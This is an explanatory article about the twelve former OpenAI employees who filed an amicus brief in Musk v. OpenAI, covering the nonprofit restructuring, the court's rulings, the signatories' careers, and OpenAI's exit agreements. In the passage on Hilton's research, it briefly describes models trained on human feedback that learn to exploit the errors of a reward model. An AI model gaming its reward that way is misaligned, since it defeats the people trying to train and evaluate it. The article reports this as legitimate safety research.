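# The twelve former OpenAI employees who signed an amicus brief in Musk v. OpenAI

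## What was the brief, and what became of it?

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court in California to accept an amicus brief objecting to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" filing, comes from people who are not parties to a case, and the judge may accept or refuse it. The case was Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the brief for the former employees, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether to accept it.

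The signatories were Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Kokotajlo, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger, Jacob Hilton, Jeffrey Wu, Neil Chowdhury, Richard Ngo, Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, Steven Adler, Todor Markov and William Saunders. Most had worked in AI safety, alignment research (how to make AI systems act as people intend) or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief about three weeks later. Within days, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that the signatories most objected to. Musk lost the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

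### The structure in dispute

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and they exclude "the private gain of any person" as a purpose. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, repeats the commitment and adds that OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this outcome.

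Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, but by 2019 its leaders expected to need billions for computing power, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), which some of the signatories later joined, lists the terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake.

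In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Musk's complaint predated this plan. He had given OpenAI roughly $38 million, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned a promise to keep it a nonprofit. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt the restructuring during the case, but she left for trial the question of whether a binding agreement had ever existed, on which lawyers disagreed. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor whom Fortune (2025) interviewed, argued that without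 a contract, a donor has no say over whether a nonprofit converts, just as a parent cannot choose a grown child's career.

### What the signatories argued

The signatories first argued that the nonprofit could not hold the business to its purpose without controlling it, so a nonprofit that agreed to give up control would "fundamentally violate its mission". NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* quotes this wording from the filing.

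They then argued that OpenAI's own leaders had shared this view. They wrote that, while they worked there, executives repeatedly told staff the structure was essential to the company's strategy. Altman had made the same point outside the company, in written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. He described a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's full control and named humanity, "not OpenAI investors", as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary.

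The fullest press account of the brief, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, reports the claim that recruiters also used the nonprofit structure to attract candidates, particularly those who worried about AI safety, and that some people turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. On this view, the restructuring would betray employees and donors who had acted on what OpenAI told them. Markov attached a sworn declaration accusing Altman of lying to staff about the company's exit agreements.

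The last step in the brief's argument concerned a promise in OpenAI's Charter that the signatories called the merge-and-assist clause. The Charter cites the risk that the final stage of AGI development will become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise would mean giving up the industry's largest prize just as it came within reach. A board that answers to a charitable mission could make that choice and defend it. The signatories argued that shareholders would instead have every reason to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They concluded that OpenAI could no longer "credibly commit" to the clause.

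This argument about incentives does not depend on anyone at OpenAI acting in bad faith. It has some force because the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values and takes enough care, so the interests of whoever governs OpenAI matter a great deal. But nobody had ever tested the clause, and the brief could not show that the nonprofit's board would have honoured it either.

### OpenAI's reply

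An OpenAI spokesperson responded that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same". The spokesperson said the company would merely be adopting the structure of other AI developers, such as Musk's company xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

The first half of that reply did not address the signatories' objection. They had said that the nonprofit would become a shareholder, as OpenAI had announced, not that it would disappear. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI also leaves out that OpenAI, unlike either company, had spent years telling donors, recruits and the Senate that a nonprofit was in charge.

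OpenAI's better argument was about money. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reports the company's argument that it could not raise what it needed while the nonprofit held control, and that the nonprofit's stake would grow with the business and pay for its charitable work. A $40 billion funding round depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. The Charter partly supports this argument, because it states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to affect how AGI turns out. A nonprofit would not protect anyone by firmly controlling a company that has fallen behind. But OpenAI had not explained why investors who wanted ordinary shares also needed the nonprofit to give up control.

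### Did the twelve back Musk?

Much of the coverage, including the Reuters headline, described the brief as supporting Musk. This has a procedural basis, since the motion's full title describes the brief as supporting the plaintiffs' opposition to OpenAI's motions to dismiss. The signatories and Musk both wanted the case to go on.

The signers had their own reasons, though. In a post on X quoted by The Decoder, Markov wrote that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that its whole point was the public interest, which required the nonprofit to keep control of the for-profit. Musk had different interests. He owned a competitor, and two months earlier he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Markov also told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so a win for Musk could cost him a lot of money. However, Markov had gone to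 work for Anthropic, another competitor. He spoke only for himself, but the brief as reported fits his description, because it is about who should control OpenAI and not what OpenAI owed Musk.

### Why the court refused it

In her order of 1 May 2025 on the motions to dismiss, Gonzalez Rogers took two sentences to deny the request to file the brief. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and does not help the court understand the legal issues it must resolve.

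A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so evidence has no place at that stage. The signatories were in effect offering testimony about what managers had told staff and why people had taken jobs, which could not help answer that question, however accurate it was. The brief also had a different subject from Musk's case, which depended on promises that he said OpenAI's founders had made to him in its early years. The signatories wrote about promises to employees, and about a Charter that OpenAI published only after Musk had left the board.

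Gonzalez Rogers had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, an AI policy advocacy group that also opposed the restructuring. She was then considering Musk's request for an injunction, a stage at which courts consider the public interest. The difference in timing most likely explains why she accepted Encode's brief and refused the former employees' brief, though she did not say so explicitly. Her refusal was not a finding that the signatories were wrong. The order let important parts of Musk's case proceed, which gave them some of the outcome they had asked for.

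### The letter to the attorneys general

By then some of them had taken the argument to officials with more power over the outcome. On 23 April 2025 Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry signed *Not for Private Gain*, a letter to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Lessig also signed, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

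Goldman (2025) explained in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI needed the approval of both attorneys general because its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and Bonta oversees charitable assets in California. Unlike Musk, both officials could enforce the charitable purpose directly, without having to prove that OpenAI had made a promise to a particular donor.

The letter's main legal argument is that the restructuring would change who can sue the directors. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general could sue if they neglected it. Directors of a public benefit corporation may balance profit against a public purpose, but only shareholders can sue them over that balance, and shareholders have a financial reason to favour profit. A promise by the new corporation to honour the merge-and-assist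 clause would therefore give little assurance, because the company could later drop it without giving a reason connected to the mission.

The letter also argued that a fair price could not make up for the loss of control. Its signers imagined a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. However well it spent the money, it would have given up its purpose.

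OpenAI replied that the restructuring would strengthen the nonprofit, and again said that some of these former employees worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked there.

### The restructuring OpenAI carried out

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter and four days after the judge's order, OpenAI announced that it no longer planned to separate the business from its nonprofit board. The signatories' influence on this decision is hard to judge. OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit, a coalition of California charities and labour groups, and two attorneys general whose consent it needed. The attorneys general probably mattered most.

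OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it, and Microsoft, the largest outside backer, received about 27 percent. The foundation controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, since its stake alone would not give it control.

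The nonprofit formally stayed in charge, which was the signatories' central demand. This weakens OpenAI's earlier claim that it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. It is less clear whether the nonprofit is in charge in practice. The foundation chooses the directors, but they now run a company with ordinary shareholders whose interests they must weigh. The signatories had asked whether people in that position would ever stop competing and help a rival, and that remains uncertain under the new structure.

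### The verdict and the appeal

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026, with Campbell among the witnesses. Musk asked the court to undo the October restructuring and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports. He also wanted damages, which press accounts put at $134 billion or $150 billion, and had asked that the money go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

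On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the limit was three years and that OpenAI had argued any harm to Musk occurred before that period. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

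OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit an "after-the-fact contrivance" by a competitor (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust or whether the restructuring betrayed one. OpenAI had contested both, arguing that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled it.

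Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Press reports don't mention a decision from that court. His prospects look poor because the jury's finding about when he should have sued is one of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

Another part of the lawsuit is unresolved. In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, as Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. Those claims concern competition between AI companies. The court could reconsider OpenAI's charitable obligations in this case only if an appeal succeeds.

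## Who were the twelve, and when and why did they leave OpenAI?

The Decoder reports that the twelve signatories worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Five mainly did technical research, five worked on policy and governance, and two tested models for dangerous capabilities. In the table below, "at least" marks a start date based on an early OpenAI publication, and a dash means later work is unconfirmed.

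| Name | Work at OpenAI | Years there | Left | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Alignment research, Superalignment team | 2021–2024 | February 2024 | Senate witness on AI oversight (September 2024) |
| Jeffrey Wu | Language models and alignment research | At least 2019–2024 | Between May and August 2024 | – |
| Carroll Wainwright | Alignment research | About 2021–2024 | May or early June 2024 | – |
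| Jacob Hilton | Training from human feedback | Until 2023 | 2023 | Alignment Research Center (2025) |
| Todor Markov | Machine learning and content moderation | At least 2019–2024 | Between May and August 2024 | Researcher at Anthropic (April 2025) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | 2022–2024 | April 2024 | AI Futures Project (2025) |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | At least 2020–2024 | Gave notice in May 2024 | – |
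| Girish Sastry | Policy research | At least 2020–2024 | Probably 2024 | – |
| Richard Ngo | Governance research | 2021–2024 | November 2024 | Planned independent research (November 2024) |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy research, AGI Readiness team | 2021–2024 | November 2024 | Eleos AI (2025) |
| Steven Adler | Safety and dangerous-capability tests | About 2020–2024 | November 2024 | Independent writing on AI safety (2025) |
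| Neil Chowdhury | Dangerous-capability tests | Until 2024 | Probably 2024 | Transluce (2025) |

At least nine of the twelve left OpenAI in 2024. Chowdhury and Sastry probably did too, since both published research as OpenAI staff that year and, according to The Decoder's dates, all twelve had left by the end of it. Hilton left in 2023.

They did not all leave for the same reason. Saunders, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Ngo said they had lost trust in OpenAI or worried about how it was handling its technology. Campbell left after OpenAI closed her team. The other seven do not appear to have given a public reason. Signing the brief does not show why they left, since someone can leave a company for a better job and still object, a year later, to what it does with its charity.

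### The two teams that closed in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

Four months later, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever supported the firing at first. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the old board then left.

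Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. According to Gizmodo (2024), OpenAI disbanded their team within days and moved its work into other research groups, with another co-founder, John Schulman, leading research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman left in August.

The two leaders gave very different impressions of why they left. Sutskever said he was leaving for a personal project and was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been "struggling for compute". Saunders supported Leike's account in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), telling a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

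Kokotajlo, who still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. In August, four months after he left, he estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. OpenAI did not give Goldman a figure, but said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

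The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. He had advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the world could manage increasingly capable AI. According to Brundage's *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, the team's economic researchers would join OpenAI's new chief economist, the other staff would move to existing teams, and some projects would pass to a new Mission Alignment team. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI later disbanded that team too and gave its members other roles.

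Brundage resigned less in protest than because he wanted to publish more freely and thought people would trust his policy advice more if it came from outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial, and he still recommended the company as a place to work on safety.

The Superalignment team had closed by 17 September 2024, when Saunders told the Senate that it "no longer exists". The local news site Piedmont Exedra, summarising Campbell's testimony at the 2026 trial, was therefore wrong to date both closures to the end of 2024.

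### Technical research

Saunders described his work in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as William_S. He joined the Alignment team in 2021 and stayed as it became the Superalignment team. He first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. One approach was to train a language model to write critiques of another model's output. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2022, people who read such critiques of a summary found more of its flaws.

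He then refined his colleague Nick Cammarata's idea for explaining features, the patterns inside a language model that respond to particular kinds of text. In research OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 produced a short description of what activated each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. To score a description, the researchers measured how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Saunders later managed a team of four whose work led to Transformer Debugger, a free tool for examining how a model's internal parts contribute to its output.

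He resigned on 15 February 2024. His post gave no reason, and when a reader asked why he had written it, he replied "No comment". He explained his decision later that year. On a podcast, he said he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI", a remark Tangermann quotes in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In the Senate, he said he resigned because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. The end of the Superalignment team can't have been his reason for leaving, because it happened three months after he resigned.

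Wu had been at OpenAI much longer. He co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 paper with five others and worked on the neuron research. In 2021 he led a study on summarising whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the full book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book, so the study was another attempt at scalable oversight.

Wainwright, like Wu and Hilton, was an author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT. The researchers collected example answers written by people and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then asked people to rank several of the model's answers to the same request, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its scores to train GPT-3 further. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT.

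In mid-May 2024, Fortune described Wainwright as an OpenAI researcher who had worked with Leike for two and a half years. By 4 June he had signed an open letter as a former employee. He therefore left within about three weeks of Leike, but the timing alone does not show why.

Hilton studied a weakness of training from human feedback. The model that predicts people's rankings only approximates their judgement, so a system trained to score well on it may learn to exploit its errors. In 2022 Hilton, Schulman and Leo Gao measured this effect and found that as training raised the predicted score, the real quality of the answers first improved and then got worse. Hilton also worked on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited what it found. He left in 2023, before the dispute over Altman and the closure of either team, and joined the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that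 does theoretical research on AI safety.

Markov's work was more varied. In 2019 he helped run an experiment in which simulated players learned to use boxes and ramps as tools by playing hide-and-seek millions of times. In 2022 he was lead author on a paper describing the system behind OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects hateful, sexual and violent text.

He has criticized OpenAI more harshly than most of the others. In the declaration he attached to the brief, he wrote that he had come to see the Charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic recruits without restraining the company (Goldman, 2025). This explains why he signed, but it is weaker evidence of why he left, because he also wrote that the restructuring plan had strengthened this view, and OpenAI announced that plan months after his departure.

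Goldman's 2024 article lists Wu and Markov among eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo suspected that the people leaving shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. But he said he could not speak for all of them, and neither Wu nor Markov confirmed his suspicion in the article.

### Policy and governance

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He said the plan at that time was for AI companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, make voluntary commitments about what to do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then offer those commitments as a template for legislation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

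By then he had been gone for four months. He said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would spend much more on safety research as its systems became more capable, and that it never did. He quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign its exit papers. He had considered leaving even before the board fired Altman, but he told Goldman that the departure of three directors concerned with AGI safety from the board afterwards "sealed the deal". He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI.

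Krueger, Sastry and Wu were among those who co-wrote the 2020 paper on GPT-3. Brundage managed Krueger, who worked in policy research. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and led work on the company's first system cards, which are reports that describe a model's risks.

She gave notice on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She wrote that she shared their concerns and had others of her own, as Business Insider reported in *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024). Her concerns included decision-making, accountability, transparency, the enforcement of OpenAI's own policies, and AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. So she objected to harms AI was already causing as well as the risk of losing control of AGI.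 She warned that tech companies can weaken their critics by dividing people who hold these different concerns.

Sastry was a lead author, with Brundage and others, of a 2024 paper on how governments could use computing power to regulate AI. Its central argument is that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, because officials can detect and count them and deny people access to them, and because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Sastry does not appear to have explained why he left.

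Ngo had worked on AI safety since 2018, first at Google DeepMind and from 2021 at OpenAI, where he also reported to Brundage. He co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which describes how AI systems trained by current methods could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. He resigned in November 2024, three weeks after Brundage.

His resignation message gave lost trust as one reason for leaving, but not the only one. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes him as having "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", which had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. He thought OpenAI was well on its way to making AGI, but he had found it much harder than he expected to contribute to making AGI go well. According to Data Center Dynamics, he also said that he had enjoyed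 his time at OpenAI and that his decision had "no single main driver".

Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models. She later moved to Brundage's policy research team, where she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents and the question of whether digital minds could be sentient. She and Adler helped write a 2023 OpenAI paper on governing AI agents. Its recommendations include that people should be able to shut an agent down and that an agent should ask for approval before taking consequential actions.

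Of the twelve, she has most directly attributed her departure to a team's closure. In her farewell message, she wrote that with Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside. She praised the company for having supported "slightly weird" policy research but said she no longer saw a place for it there. She was also unsettled by some of the changes of the previous year.

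She gave more detail when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026. She testified that OpenAI had offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but that none of the openings she saw matched the work she wanted to do. She also said that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. OpenAI could fairly answer that it did not push her out, but her complaint was about the work rather than her own job. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

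### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Adler spent four years on safety at OpenAI. Besides his work on AI agents, he contributed to Markov's moderation paper and helped develop tests of whether models could do seriously dangerous things. He was lead author on a 2024 proposal for "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

He left in mid-November 2024 but did not announce it until January 2025. His announcement drew attention because he said AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity in the race to AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. He was criticizing the whole industry and did not give this as his reason for leaving. He left within a month of Brundage, as did Ngo, but it would be a guess to say that he too left because the AGI Readiness team closed.

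Chowdhury worked on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for abilities that could cause severe harm. These include the ability to do AI research, because a model that can improve other models might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to oversee it. Chowdhury helped build MLE-bench, which measures this ability with 75 machine-learning competitions originally set for people. He also led the work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that human engineers had checked for fairness. He then joined Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. He does not appear to have said why he left OpenAI.

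### How far they represent OpenAI's staff

The twelve were a small part of OpenAI's workforce, which had about 770 employees in November 2023. Gizmodo reported that more than 700 of those employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Saunders and Kokotajlo are not among the 702 names on an early copy of that letter.

However, the letter is a poor measure of what the other employees thought about safety. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that their equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company did well commercially, and that most employees seemed content after Altman's return. Some of those who signed may have shared the twelve's worries and still thought the board had handled the firing badly.

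The signatories do not speak for all of OpenAI's safety staff. Kokotajlo estimated that slightly more than half of the people working on AGI safety were still there in August 2024. The twelve were also not all at OpenAI at the same time. Hilton had left before the events of 2024, and Kokotajlo arrived years after Wu and Markov. But several of them had worked on the methods OpenAI used to train and test its models, and at least three of the five policy researchers had worked closely with the man who advised its board on AGI. They were well placed to judge how OpenAI treated that work, but much less able to describe the views of the people who built and sold its products.

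## What did OpenAI's exit agreements forbid, and how did the signatories challenge them?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Of the twelve, Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement and Hilton signed it. Krueger was not bound by one, either because she declined to sign or because OpenAI never offered it to her.

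### What the papers said

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, but the ban on "derogatory" statements could also cover true ones. Anyone who broke the agreement became liable, without limit, for the damages OpenAI might incur.

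The employee also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the first Vox report on the papers, quoted by Futurism. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed. More than 500 people might have signed, according to an estimate in the LessWrong post.

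One former employee, who later worked at the AI testing organisation METR, commented under the post that lawyers had since told her the agreement was unlikely to hold up in court. When she signed, she had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But few people want to test that assumption when the company can take away most of their savings.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they earned, or "vested," over time. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the agreement itself expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee got legal advice and declined to sign, OpenAI instead threatened to exclude him from future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could usually sell shares only at sales the company arranged, so he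 would have kept his shares but been unable to turn them into money.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but took on no new ones. On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that donors compensate him, and Kokotajlo replied that the equity "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When another reader asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that his family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million.

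He said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI in the future, but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He objected to the restriction itself, and when he refused to sign, he expected to lose his vested equity. OpenAI later said it would never take vested equity, even from people who, like him, had not signed.

### From the disclosures to the releases

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, in the week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity but said he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

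On 22 May Vox published the documents themselves. OpenAI then went further than Altman's apology, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

Hilton was among those it contacted. He had signed about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", he wrote in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*. He had left on good terms and had no plans to criticise the company, but the contract disappointed him. In the LessWrong discussion he called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to issue these agreements so widely. He also thought the post exaggerated their reach. It interpreted a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships as a ban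 on anything that might hurt its business, but Hilton thought the clause was only meant to stop people taking those relationships for themselves. He added that enforcing the agreements would have looked so bad that their main effect depended on how constrained people felt.

The release emails were inconsistent. Some said OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while others lifted only the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff or customers. The former employee who had worked at METR pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Another asked OpenAI's permission before mentioning the release, because the secrecy clause still seemed to apply. The LessWrong post initially counted only five people who had publicly reported being released. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, was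 nonetheless confident that OpenAI had released people widely, because about half a dozen former employees she had already been speaking to all told her so.

### What did Altman know?

Altman's apology depends on his claim that he did not know about the threat to equity, which the documents make hard to accept without further explanation. On 10 April 2023 he signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI employees' equity. Those papers cancelled the vested equity of departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days. They also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to choose who could take part in share sales. Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

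Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know about the clauses. The documents prove that he approved the clauses, but not that he read them or knew how his staff used them. Chief executives sign a lot of long documents, so he could have been either careless or dishonest. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

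In a three-page declaration attached to the amicus brief in April 2025, Markov recalled a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, according to Futurism. Vox then published the papers with Altman's signature. Markov wrote that these events led him to believe Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" and was therefore "very likely lying" to them about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. OpenAI had presented the Charter to staff as the basis of all its strategic decisions, but Markov now considered it a "smoke screen".

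The clauses, the signatures and Altman's public denial are on record. Markov's account of the meeting is testimony that nobody cross-examined, because the judge refused the brief. Markov inferred from the signatures that Altman knew about the clauses and lied, and a reasonable person could share that inference. The claim about the Charter is much weaker, because even if Altman did lie about an employment contract, it would not follow that OpenAI's leaders never meant what they had published about AGI. Markov swore to his declaration, which is a reason to think he believed it but does not make his inferences stronger.

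OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, Goldman reported.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Former employees released from non-disparagement were still bound by their confidentiality agreements. They could now say that OpenAI was reckless, but not necessarily describe what they had seen there. On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright addressed this problem in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with thirteen signers. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of them signed anonymously, so others of the twelve who signed the brief may have signed the letter too. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

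The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
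4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had by then conceded much of the first request. The fourth was the most demanding, because it would let employees judge for themselves that the proper channels had failed and then disclose company secrets. The signers tried to limit this by agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first raise concerns through a proper anonymous process once one existed. Companies still have a real interest in secrecy, and The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

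The letter also said that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to make AI companies accept oversight. Ten months later, the same four people signed a brief defending one such structure, OpenAI's nonprofit control. The two positions are compatible, since the four could want to keep a safeguard that they did not expect to solve the problem by itself.

Platformer complained that the letter gave few details about what the companies had done wrong, but acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain this. OpenAI responded that "rigorous debate is crucial". It had also set up an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns, which partly met the second request, although the hotline was the company's own and not an independent body.

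### Regulators and legislation

According to The Information, whistleblowers also reported OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. None of the twelve appears to have said publicly that they were involved.

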